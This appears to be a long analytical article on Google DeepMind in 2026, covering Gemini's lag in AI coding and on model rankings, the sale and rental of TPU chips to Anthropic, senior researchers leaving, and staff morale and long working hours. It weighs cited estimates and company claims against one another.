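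Google responded to the coding problem mostly in 2026. From the start of the year it gave coding more researchers and computing power, according to the Journal. By April it had a "strike team", with Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. Kavukcuoglu was also trying to unite the company's internal coding tools, and DeepMind had formed a new coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud. By then, at least half a year had passed since the summer when, according to the engineers, the mistakes began. Siegler thinks coding took OpenAI by surprise too, but that OpenAI recovered quickly with Codex. If so, Google's slow recovery did as much damage as its early neglect.

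### How far behind Gemini was

Google briefly had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, Hill-Smith told Nolan. In May 2026 it was still close. thezvi, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, listed the scores after the conference:

| Model | Developer | Index score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 57.2 |
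| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 |

Google's flagship, then three months old, was level with Opus and three points behind GPT-5.5. Even a modestly better Pro might have put Google back in the lead. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that the new Flash came first on one test of agents and one of understanding images, but trailed the leading models on overall intelligence, knowledge and coding. Digital Applied (2026) put it eighth on the index a few days after its release.

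Customers were divided over 3.5 Flash. Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, praised its mix of speed and quality, according to The Next Web. Freddy Vega, who runs the Latin American education company Platzi, found it slower and more expensive than the previous Flash and far less capable than competing models. His team had moved to Anthropic.

By August Google had fallen a long way in the rankings. Hill-Smith told Nolan that 3.6 Flash, which he called the strongest model Google had shipped, was behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. That would make Google sixth or seventh. Kan and colleagues, using the same firm's data, put it eighth or ninth "depending on how you count". The two estimates probably differ in which Chinese labs they include.

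In early September, 3.8 Flash, by then Google's best model on the index, ranked tenth. This ranking lists models, and one company can hold several places, so it isn't directly comparable with the August rankings of developers. It is comparable with the May ranking, in which 3.5 Flash was eighth. Google updated Flash three times between May and September but fell two places because its competitors improved faster. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had just overtaken all of Google's models, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, taunted Google on X with "gemini who?"

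Rankings don't show how far apart models are, and by September the gap was small on some coding tasks. DeepSWE tests whether an agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of the runs, Fortune reported. Gemini cost $2.36 per task on average, while Opus cost $11.84, about five times as much. Gemini took more steps and wrote more text, but it cost less because its tokens were much cheaper. This is a good result for a small model, though Anthropic also had Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were more advanced than Opus.

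Nobody outside Google and its testers knows how 3.5 Pro would have ranked. On 6 July, Wallstreetcn had predicted in its headline about a 17 July release that the model would far outperform Fable 5 at front-end work, the visible part of websites and apps. Kan and colleagues told clients on 9 July that, according to industry chatter, it was roughly as good as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. Both claims were rumours, but Google's decision to drop the model fits the lower estimate much better.

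### Whether Google needed the best model

Google responded to critics in July by saying that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them cheap for customers. On that month's earnings call, Pichai said he was excited about Google's progress at the frontier and confident that Gemini would keep its leading position, according to IT之家. At the time, Gemini did not hold a leading position on the Artificial Analysis index. In August, the company conceded the weakness in coding.

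Demand for Gemini kept growing meanwhile. Google said that its services for developers processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first and 10 billion the quarter before. The increase was six billion tokens a minute in both quarters, though Kan and colleagues read the drop in percentage growth, from 60% to 38%, as a slowdown. Google also told Bloomberg that its Gemini app and AI Mode, the chatbot-style version of its search engine, had each passed a billion users, although its newest Pro model dated from February.

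This is roughly what Hill-Smith would expect. He told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic because so much of what they do depends on them. Google also owns popular apps, a cloud business and a chip design, which he thinks could well make up for a weaker model. His argument is about Google as a whole and is less comforting for DeepMind, whose job is to build the model. It also assumes that customers will stay with Google's products while they wait for a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic now build their own products as well as selling models, and Bloomberg warned that the longer Google went without a top model, the more time they would have to win over consumers, developers and businesses.

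## Was DeepMind short of computing power because Google sold it to rivals?

Many DeepMind researchers could not get the computing power they wanted, while Google rented large amounts of it to its competitor Anthropic. The rentals probably made the shortage worse, but the evidence that they delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro is much weaker. The outright chip sales that critics emphasise began too late to have caused the delay.

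### What Google does with its chips

DeepMind needs TPUs to train new models and to run the smaller experiments that lead to them. A finished model uses chips every time someone runs it, so Search, the Gemini app and Google's business software use more capacity as they grow. Google Cloud also supplies chips to outside customers, who run their own models on them. AI researcher Oren Etzioni says "Every TPU has three suitors" in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report from May.

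Google was short of chips for serving Gemini as well as for research. In June it limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. On the July earnings call, Pichai said Google was still "supply-constrained" and called this a sign of momentum. The finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, added that Google had been saying so for several quarters and that demand still outpaced its investment, according to the transcript on the financial site AllMind.

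Google both rents out and sells its chips, called TPUs. Renters use the chips in Google's data centres for the length of the contract. When Google sells whole TPU systems, it delivers them to data centres outside its own network and permanently loses the use of the chips. It made its first such deliveries in the second quarter of 2026.

Renting out chips for years is nearly the same as selling them. Anthropic's deal with Google runs for five years, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, and Google presented a new TPU generation in both 2025 and 2026. If Google keeps up that pace, chips that come back after five years will be several generations old.

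Google can't quickly replace them either. Pichai said in October that the current supply reflected choices he had made in 2024 and that Google planned two to three years ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). A new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity in 2027.

A source told CNBC that Google divides computing capacity among research, products and Cloud customers years in advance, but that priorities can shift with little notice, according to *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, The Decoder's summary of the August CNBC report. DeepMind's researchers have no contract for their share, so when Google has fewer chips than it planned for, it can take them from an internal project much more easily than from a customer who could sue.

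### The SemiAnalysis argument

Two days after the leadership change, Kan and colleagues argued in SemiAnalysis that Google had traded DeepMind's long-term prospects for Cloud revenue. They estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic in direct sales. That share excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents and the many hundreds of thousands more that it and Meta have agreed to rent.

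They estimate Gemini's revenue at $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. They expect Google Cloud to be earning over $73 billion a year from other companies' AI by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. They think Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has won a long internal fight over chips, and that Gemini will not regain the lead.

These figures are all estimates by a firm that sells such data, and the article refers readers to its paid products throughout. Public information allows a rough check of the sales forecast. SemiAnalysis prices TPU systems at about $35 billion per gigawatt of electrical power, the usual measure of capacity, so $120 billion buys about 3.4 gigawatts. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* cites CNBC's figure of 3.5 gigawatts for the capacity that Anthropic agreed in April to use from 2027, so the forecast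 is about the right size.

The other check gives less support to Ashkenazi's statement that ordinary Cloud contracts made up the "vast majority" of the backlog. Cloud's backlog, the contracted work it has not yet recorded as revenue, is $514 billion. SemiAnalysis thinks that Google has over $150 billion of TPU system orders still to deliver. Those orders would be 29% of the backlog, leaving 71% for ordinary contracts, so "vast majority" would be a generous description.

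The comparison between Cloud and Gemini is also lopsided because it sets a forecast for late 2027 against Gemini's revenue in mid-2026. The $12 billion can't include Gemini's contribution to Google Search, which earned $63.3 billion in the second quarter alone. Some of Cloud's revenue comes from Gemini, too. In *Google Cloud CEO* (2026), an interview with the YouTube host Matthew Berman, Kurian said that Google's own models accounted for a significant part of Cloud's growth.

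SemiAnalysis has a better point about the length of the contracts. It says Meta and SpaceX also rent out spare capacity but can take it back for their own researchers. Google made long commitments to Gemini's most important competitors. Anthropic could have bought other chips, since it also uses Nvidia's and Amazon's, and Amazon is its main training partner. But chips were scarce across the industry, so Anthropic would probably have struggled to replace several gigawatts.

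Berman asked Kurian why Google didn't hoard its computing power, if the first company to reach AGI might win everything. "You have to make money to fund all of this", Kurian replied. He said Google always balanced what it gave other companies against its own needs, and that selling chips more widely helped it get better terms from suppliers. He said Cloud's share of Alphabet's capital was about half, but would not say how much of Google's capacity went to training.

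### One gigawatt, sold or kept

SemiAnalysis estimates that Google can sell one gigawatt of TPU systems for $35 billion at an operating margin in the low 30s percent, which leaves about $11 billion in profit. If Google keeps the systems, it still spends the other $24 billion, and they must bring in $35 billion over their life to match the sale. Over five years that is $7 billion a year, more than half of what SemiAnalysis thinks Gemini earns in total.

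By that measure Google should sell, but $7 billion is less than 3% of what Search brings in, which is about $253 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. If the extra gigawatt gave Google a model good enough to stop that share of searches from moving to ChatGPT or Claude, keeping the chips would pay about as well as selling them. The real break-even share is higher, because the chips also need power and not all revenue is profit. The right choice depends on how much a better model would protect Google's main business, which nobody can measure in advance.

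Kurian argues that selling now could leave DeepMind with more chips later. The $35 billion from the sale would pay for nearly one and a half gigawatts of new systems. But with a planning time of two to three years, those systems might not arrive until 2028 or 2029. Such a delay could matter, because Google's return to the front with Gemini 3 lasted only a few months.

### How badly Google needed the money

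Alphabet's second-quarter results partly support Kurian. Cloud was growing much faster than the company as a whole, but Alphabet was spending more on data centres and chips than its operations brought in. The third-quarter figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet revenue | $119.8 billion (up 24% in a year) | $127.6 billion (up 25%) |
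| Google Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion (up 82%) | $30.7 billion (up 103%) |
| Google Cloud operating income | $8.8 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Cash from operations | $39.1 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Tokens processed per minute for developers | About 22 billion | Nearly 32 billion |

Albergotti noted that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time since its 2004 listing. The company still added $15 billion to its planned capital expenditure for 2026, mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than expected. It also raised $49.6 billion from shares and $20.3 billion from bonds during the quarter, according to BTW Media.

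Alphabet could have afforded to keep more chips for DeepMind, though. It ended June with $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities. TPU system sales also weren't bringing in much revenue yet. Google has to build the systems before it can record the revenue, and Ashkenazi expected the vast majority of it in 2027.

Gemini's token volume adds to the pressure on capacity, because every token Gemini processes uses chips that DeepMind could otherwise use for research. After the slowdown SemiAnalysis had noted, growth sped up again to about 45% in the third quarter. Fortune pointed out that a shortage of computing power gives Google a commercial reason to keep improving Flash, which is cheaper to run. A shortage can therefore hold back a Pro model even if outside customers take no chips from the team building it.

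Alphabet also has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. It first invested $300 million in April 2023, has since put in $13.3 billion, and has committed up to $30 billion more, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of capacity from Google Cloud, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors.

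Some of the money Google invests in Anthropic can come back to Google as payment for computing power. Google also records a profit when Anthropic's valuation rises. Of Alphabet's $112 billion in second-quarter net income, $77.1 billion came from gains on its investments, mostly in Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet's shareholders therefore get part of the benefit if Claude beats Gemini, though that is little comfort to the DeepMind researchers competing with it.

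### Google's claim that research came first

Pichai told analysts in July that Google's first priority for its TPUs was what it needed "to compete at the frontier". Core products such as Search and YouTube came next, along with Cloud, where Google gave priority to serving its own models. In October he said this policy meant "forgoing short-term revenues". He didn't say how much revenue Google gave up or how much capacity research received, and nobody outside Google can check whether it followed that order.

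DeepMind could have run short even with priority access to the chips. Google's management decides what frontier work needs, and a researcher with an unusual idea may not qualify for them. Hoodline (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google was setting up executive councils to divide computing power, which suggests that the older arrangements weren't settling the disputes.

Pichai also presented selling TPU systems as a way to protect DeepMind. He argued that if customers put TPUs in their own data centres, Google can keep more of its available capacity for itself. His argument holds if Google is mainly short of buildings and electricity, because it couldn't run the chips it sells anyway. But if it is mainly short of chips, selling them leaves fewer for DeepMind.

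For some large Cloud customers, Google rented capacity from other companies. Pichai admitted that this could be very expensive for the first few months but expected the customers to be worth it over several years. This left Google's own chips free for other uses, so not all of Cloud's growth took computing power from DeepMind.

Hassabis did not complain about chips when departures came up in a June interview with Semafor, held on stage at the Cannes Lions festival after Shazeer and Jumper had left. He said that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab and won its fair share of top talent. The reporter describes access to TPUs as one of the most compelling recruiting tools in the industry, but the article doesn't quote Hassabis on TPU clusters.

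### What researchers said about the shortage

Several former DeepMind researchers told Bloomberg on the record that they had lacked computing power. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to work on the problem, but concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google and left to found a startup, Elorian. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers who didn't work on language models risked having no chips.

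According to Anna Goldie, Google offered her more computing power to persuade her not to leave and start a company, so it evidently had some available when it wanted to keep someone. She left anyway and says her startup, Ricursive Intelligence, has obtained about as much as Google had offered.

Most of these complaints are about projects that competed with Gemini for chips. Dai said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Customers like Anthropic did not cause that pause.

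Ioannis Antonoglou's complaint is more relevant to Gemini's later trouble with coding. He worked on Gemini and felt that Google gave too little computing power to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model for particular kinds of work, such as writing code. But he left in 2024, long before Gemini 3.5 Pro, and co-founded a competing AI company. The others also work at startups, which benefit if people believe that good researchers can't get enough chips at Google.

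More recent complaints are anonymous. CNBC reported in August that many researchers were frustrated by their limited access to TPUs while Google Cloud sold the chips to competitors. Insiders who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed a general shortage at DeepMind. Those who spoke to Axios in July instead pointed to morale and the neglect of agentic coding. If a lack of chips had been the obvious reason for the flagship's delay, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

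### Whether the sales could have delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro

The direct sales that SemiAnalysis emphasises can't explain why Google missed its June date. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google sold only $1.2 billion of TPU systems in the second quarter, or about 30 megawatts. The large deliveries come later and could affect Gemini 4 and its successors.

Chip rentals are a more plausible cause. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring well over a gigawatt of computing capacity into operation in 2026. Giving up that capacity may have looked less risky then, a month before Gemini 3 returned Google to the frontier. With more of those chips, DeepMind could have tested more versions of Pro at once, though nobody knows whether any would have been good enough to release.

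Gemini 4 may have taken more computing power from 3.5 Pro than Anthropic did. Pichai said in July that Google had begun its most ambitious training run yet, for Gemini 4, and was putting much of its computing power into it. He said Google would need this larger model to compete at the frontier. Google had shown in 2024 that it would halt other research for a big training run, and by July it had good reason to favour Gemini 4 over 3.5 Pro, which was late and barely better than Flash.

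## Who left DeepMind, why, and was it an exodus?

In the summer of 2026 DeepMind lost all three of Gemini's joint leaders and the scientist who had led AlphaFold, but it was still hiring more researchers and engineers than it lost. The phrase "an exodus of AI talent", from the headline of The Week's *Google* (2026), describes the people at the top much better than the staff as a whole.

### The people who left

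Google took computing power away from one of Noam Shazeer's projects shortly before he announced in mid-June that he was joining OpenAI. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic*, by Love, Mascarenhas and Metz, reports that the computing power went to a DeepMind team in London. Google wanted its teams to collaborate more on pre-training, the first stage of development, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Shazeer co-led Gemini and was also working on a new variant of the transformer, which one source said was giving promising results. Nobody has shown that he left because of the lost computing power, though other researchers have given that reason for leaving.

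About a day later, John Jumper, who was famous for AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic. The Decoder notes that he and Jonas Adler, a colleague from AlphaFold, had moved earlier in the year to "Code Strike", the group Google assembled to improve its AI coding. His exit therefore hurt Google in the area where it was furthest behind.

On 24 June Love and colleagues reported that Adler and another AlphaFold veteran, Alexander Pritzel, were also leaving for Anthropic. People inside Google saw both as key contributors to Gemini. The same day, Arthur Conmy, who had worked on Gemini 2.5 and coding, announced that he would join Anthropic to work on AI safety. These losses came too late to have caused Gemini's weakness in coding, which Bloomberg had reported in April. They may have made it harder to fix, because Google was changing Gemini's training data that same month.

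David Silver had already left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Silver was one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. His new company raised a $1.1 billion seed round at a $5.1 billion valuation. Nolan also names two other long-serving researchers who left, Lasse Espeholt and Wojciech Czarnecki, who is now chief technology officer at the company Fundamental. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that several others resigned because they feared where AI was heading.

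| Person | Exit announced or reported (2026) | Work at Google | Next step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | First half of the year | AlphaGo and its successors | Founded Ineffable Intelligence | Nolan |
| Noam Shazeer | Mid-June | Co-led Gemini | OpenAI | Love and colleagues |
| John Jumper | Mid-June | Led AlphaFold, then worked on coding | Anthropic | The Decoder |
| Jonas Adler | 24 June | AlphaFold, then Gemini's coding | Anthropic | Love and colleagues |
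| Alexander Pritzel | 24 June | AlphaFold, then model training | Anthropic | Love and colleagues |
| Arthur Conmy | 24 June | Gemini 2.5 and coding | Anthropic, on AI safety | Love and colleagues |
| Bilal Chughtai | August | Research | Resigned over AI risk | Financial Express |
| Robert O'Callahan | September | Tools for designing chips | Independent work on debugging tools | Financial Express |

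The four founders of Discovery Loop left in August. Later that month, DeepMind hired a new vice president of research, Barret Zoph, who had spent six years at Google Brain and later led post-training research at OpenAI, according to CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*. His post-training experience was useful to a lab that was behind in coding.

### What happened to the AlphaFold team

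The Financial Times accurately reported in July that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the lab had organised its projects around "grand challenges", and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems that assist scientists in many fields and might eventually automate parts of their work.

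The AlphaFold team broke up gradually. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* wrongly puts the break-up less than a year after the Nobel Prize, which dates from October 2024. Team members went to Gemini projects, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs, so many of them still work on science.

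Estimates of how many left depend on what counts as leaving. The AlphaFold2 paper, published in 2021, has 29 named authors. The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter had left the company, while Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work, counted 13, or 45%, as having left DeepMind. People who moved to Isomorphic have left DeepMind but still work for Alphabet, which probably explains much of the gap. A team that loses about 11% of its remaining members each year will have lost 45% after five years, so the total doesn't imply a sudden flight.

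Outside scientists were unworried by the break-up. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that showed how well AlphaFold worked, told Scientific American that it was "not surprising", because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had passed it. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done the same. DeepMind has kept AlphaFold's database and prediction server online, and other groups have built their own versions. This is reassuring for biologists who use AlphaFold, but DeepMind fared worse, because it moved Jumper and Adler from science to Gemini's coding, then lost both to Anthropic within months.

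### The reasons they gave

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper had said publicly why he was leaving when Kahn (2026) examined their exits on 23 June in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. In a warm announcement, Jumper called DeepMind a "special place" (The Indian Express, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*) and thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after he finished his doctorate (The Next Web, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

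Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money was the main reason and thought he would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently said the company wanted to do more in biology, and Kahn described a sense that science was less of a priority at DeepMind than it had been just before ChatGPT. Jumper's transfer to a coding team makes this explanation more plausible, since it would have given him a reason to look elsewhere if he wanted to return to biology. But this is still a journalist's judgment of Jumper's character, and Anthropic had not said what he would work on.

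Employees who spoke to Fortune gave more weight to money. They said that cash-rich rivals were poaching aggressively and that engineers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", one said. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was considering a listing as early as the autumn.

At that price, though, people who joined earlier had already made the largest gains. For a new employee's shares to rise tenfold, Anthropic would have to be worth nearly $10 trillion, about twice as much as Alphabet that summer. Shares in a startup such as Silver's have much more room to grow, but are also much more likely to end up worthless. Someone moving to Anthropic in June 2026 could still become very rich, but more from the size of the share award than from the listing.

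The DeepMind workers who spoke to Fortune in August said some staff were tired of being behind, and described this as one of several overlapping reasons people left. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic could promise researchers less bureaucracy and a more concentrated effort to build superintelligence. Current and former employees routinely described Google to Kahn as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer had left Google once before, in 2021, frustrated by its slowness in releasing a chatbot.

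Others left after DeepMind had become a different kind of organisation from the one they joined. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews of research papers and a six-month embargo on some about generative AI. Researchers care about publishing because it is how colleagues elsewhere learn about their work. DeepMind said it remained committed to publication.

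Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that the lab's hiring worsened at about the time it tightened these rules. The stricter rules may explain why some people left to found companies or work in more open settings. They don't explain well why 39% of recent leavers, by Zeki's count, went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep much of their best work secret.

A smaller group left for reasons of conscience. Alex Turner and others resigned over Google's defence contracts. O'Callahan, whose team was making AI cheaper and faster to run, wrote that companies racing towards superintelligence were "inherently irresponsible" and that he had found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that didn't accelerate AI. He said he timed his exit around a long-planned backpacking trip with friends. He wrote that his resignation had nothing to do with the others, although Financial Express described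 it as part of a wave.

Public statements are a biased guide to why people left. Founders want to promote their companies and protesters want to be heard, so both have reason to explain themselves, but a researcher who leaves for a larger share award has no reason to tell anybody. Leavers' public statements therefore probably understate the role of money. The anonymous employees may overstate it, since they are guessing at why their colleagues left.

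### How Google tried to keep people

Google answered the competing offers mostly with money. One engineer told Nolan that the company had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and had raised pay earlier, when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. Neither the engineer nor Google said how much it paid or to how many people. Google said it focused on attracting people who shared DeepMind's mission.

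Kahn describes a special class of stock options that vest faster than usual, giving employees full rights to them sooner. He thinks Shazeer and Jumper probably received them. Fast vesting makes an award more attractive beside a huge offer from Meta, but it also weakens the usual incentive to stay, since employees who leave lose only the options that haven't vested.

Google could also make leaving inconvenient in Britain, where the law allows non-compete clauses. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months. A person familiar with the situation told Love and colleagues that Jumper would probably not start at Anthropic until 2027. Non-competes delay the benefit to a rival, but DeepMind still loses the researcher's work immediately.

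The extra pay did not stop Meta from hiring DeepMind staff. By Zeki's count, 21% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta, second only to the 25% who went to Anthropic. More people might have gone to Meta without the bonuses, but nobody outside Google can check that.

### Google's own figures

Google disputes that employees are leaving in large numbers over its Pentagon contract. In July it told Axios that attrition among AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that candidates accepted more than 90% of its AI job offers. If accurate, these figures are decent evidence against a general exodus from Google.

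They are much weaker evidence about its leading researchers, because an attrition rate gives the same weight to a new graduate as to the co-leader of Gemini. The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for DeepMind:

| Invented lab | First half of year 1 | First half of year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| People who leave | 60 | 48 |
| Attrition rate | 6% | 4% |
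| Model leaders at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Model leaders who leave | 1 | 6 |

The invented lab could truthfully announce that attrition had fallen by a third, even though it had just lost six of the ten people who ran its models. Something similar may have happened at Google. Gemini had three joint leaders, and losing all of them would barely change the attrition rate across thousands of people.

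Google's figure covers only the first half of the year, so it leaves out Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le, who resigned five weeks after that period ended. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel announced or planned their exits in June but may have stayed on the payroll for longer, in which case the figure leaves them out too. Google also gave only the direction of the change, so its statement would be true whether the figure fell from 10% to 9.9% or to 5%.

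Even with an overall acceptance rate above 90%, Google could be doing poorly in the competition that matters most, for candidates with offers from several leading labs. Recruiters often sound out candidates before making a formal offer, and researchers who would rather work at Anthropic may never apply to Google, so the rate can miss people who would have turned Google down.

### What outside data show

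Zeki has the most detailed independent figures. It used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reports that in the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind in these jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. In 2025, Meta's ratio was three to one, OpenAI's was 5.7 to one and Anthropic's was 22 to one.

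With two arrivals for every departure, DeepMind is still growing. The fall from 12 may also be overstated, because DeepMind and Google Brain merged in the quarter Zeki used as its starting point. The article doesn't say whether Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals, which would make the early figure far too high.

The ratio can also fall without any extra departures. Suppose a lab loses 50 people a year and hires 600, for a ratio of 12. If it still loses 50 but hires only 100, the ratio drops to two. Zeki's figures and Google's lower attrition can therefore both be correct if Google slowed its hiring, as it may have done in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind's share of such hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki says that hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If it grew that fast in this region, DeepMind was hiring roughly 30% fewer people there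 than three years before.

Fast growth helps explain the other labs' ratios too. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by 97%, compared with 27% at DeepMind, which started from a much larger base. A company that more than doubles in a year will have a high ratio almost regardless of how many people leave.

Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, which would be worrying for Gemini, but its figures don't establish one. Over 12 months, 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in these areas, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The specialists' share of the staff probably fell, but their number fell only if fewer than about 1.2 people joined for each one who left. If 200 people joined for every 100 who left, for example, DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists and lost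 about 19.

An older figure from the venture capital firm SignalFire is less favourable to DeepMind. In 2025 it found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Some of this reflects Anthropic's rapid hiring from every lab, but Zeki's later figures also show Anthropic as the top destination for people leaving DeepMind. The flow to Anthropic was therefore well established a year before Jumper joined the company.

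None of these figures measures the loss of leaders. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so it may have left out Shazeer and Jumper, both vice presidents. Non-compete clauses could also distort its count, because someone waiting to start a new job may not have updated their public profile.

Google could show whether there was an exodus by publishing DeepMind's attrition by seniority, where the leavers went, and how often it kept people who had rival offers. Outsiders could find part of the answer by checking where the senior contributors named in Gemini's technical reports work now, then doing the same for comparable models from other labs. If DeepMind had lost a much larger share of these people than its rivals over the same period, it would be fair to call it an exodus of leading researchers, even while its total staff kept growing.

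## What lowered morale, and did low morale delay the models?

DeepMind's staff had several reasons to be unhappy in the summer of 2026. Google had fallen behind for the second time in four years, some engineers were working 60-hour weeks, others complained that they never saw Hassabis, and a minority were angry that the US military could use Gemini for classified work. The neglect of coding came before the low morale, so low morale probably didn't start the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, though it may have made the problem harder to fix.

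### Catching up for the second time

All four people who spoke to Nolan said having to catch up again had hurt morale. By late 2025 Google had done so well that OpenAI declared its own "code red" over Gemini. Within months Google was behind again, and many of the people who had just helped it catch up had to repeat the effort.

One employee told Axios in July, "We're behind." Axios's sources disagreed about what had lowered morale most. Some blamed the military deal, while others said people were burned out from always feeling one step behind competitors. When Google released its smaller models that month, executives at competing labs publicly taunted Google's leaders by asking when the more powerful ones would be ready.

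Google replied that it was "feeling good" about the new Flash models, its plans and the demand from customers. This describes the company's outlook, not its engineers' morale. Axios offered a better reason for calm when it wrote that AI companies constantly overtake each other and leads rarely last. But that only reassures people who expect to lead next, and in July DeepMind's engineers had a flagship model that kept failing to improve enough on Flash.

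### Sixty-hour weeks

The engineer who told Nolan about the neglect of coding also said, "I've been pushing 60-hour weeks for quite a long time". The engineer said people worked so hard because they felt they were in a race and had to catch up, but that telling them to do it constantly "usually doesn't work that well, and people do burn out". The wording suggests that managers were asking for these hours, though Nolan does not identify a manager or an instruction.

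Google replied by pointing to researchers who had publicly said they were excited, but people can be excited about a project and also worn out by it. Nobody has published figures on how long DeepMind's staff work, so there is no way to know whether this engineer's week was typical.

Records from the First World War provide better evidence on whether such weeks achieve much. Britain suspended its limits on working hours in munitions plants during the war, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. The government then set up a committee on the workers' health, whose investigators recorded how long people worked and how much they produced. Pencavel (2014) re-examined those records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*. Most of the workers were women paid by the piece, so the factories had a reliable count of their output. In one set of records, the working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours.

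Pencavel, an economist at Stanford, found that output rose in proportion to hours worked up to a threshold and more slowly above it. Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014) puts the threshold at 49 hours a week. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* gives the estimates from the 2015 version of the study, which used 122 weekly observations. Below 49 hours, 1% more hours came with 1% more output. At 49 hours or more, they came with only 0.17% more output, and the true figure could be zero.

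Going from 49 hours to 60 is a 22% increase, but by Pencavel's estimate it would raise output by about 3.5%, so the 11 extra hours would add less output than two ordinary hours. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 7%. The wartime committee had similarly concluded about Sunday work that "seven days' labour only produces six days' output".

This supports the engineer's remark that constant crunch doesn't work well, but it does not show that crunch causes delays. The women who worked 60 hours still produced slightly more than they would have in 49. If DeepMind's engineers were like them, the long weeks barely sped up Gemini 3.5 Pro but did not delay it.

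Crunch that goes on for months could be worse. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) again used munitions records, this time to study how one week's hours affected the next week's output. He argued that a long week leaves too little time to recover, so later work suffers. This is closer to what the engineer described, and such overwork could eventually slow a project down.

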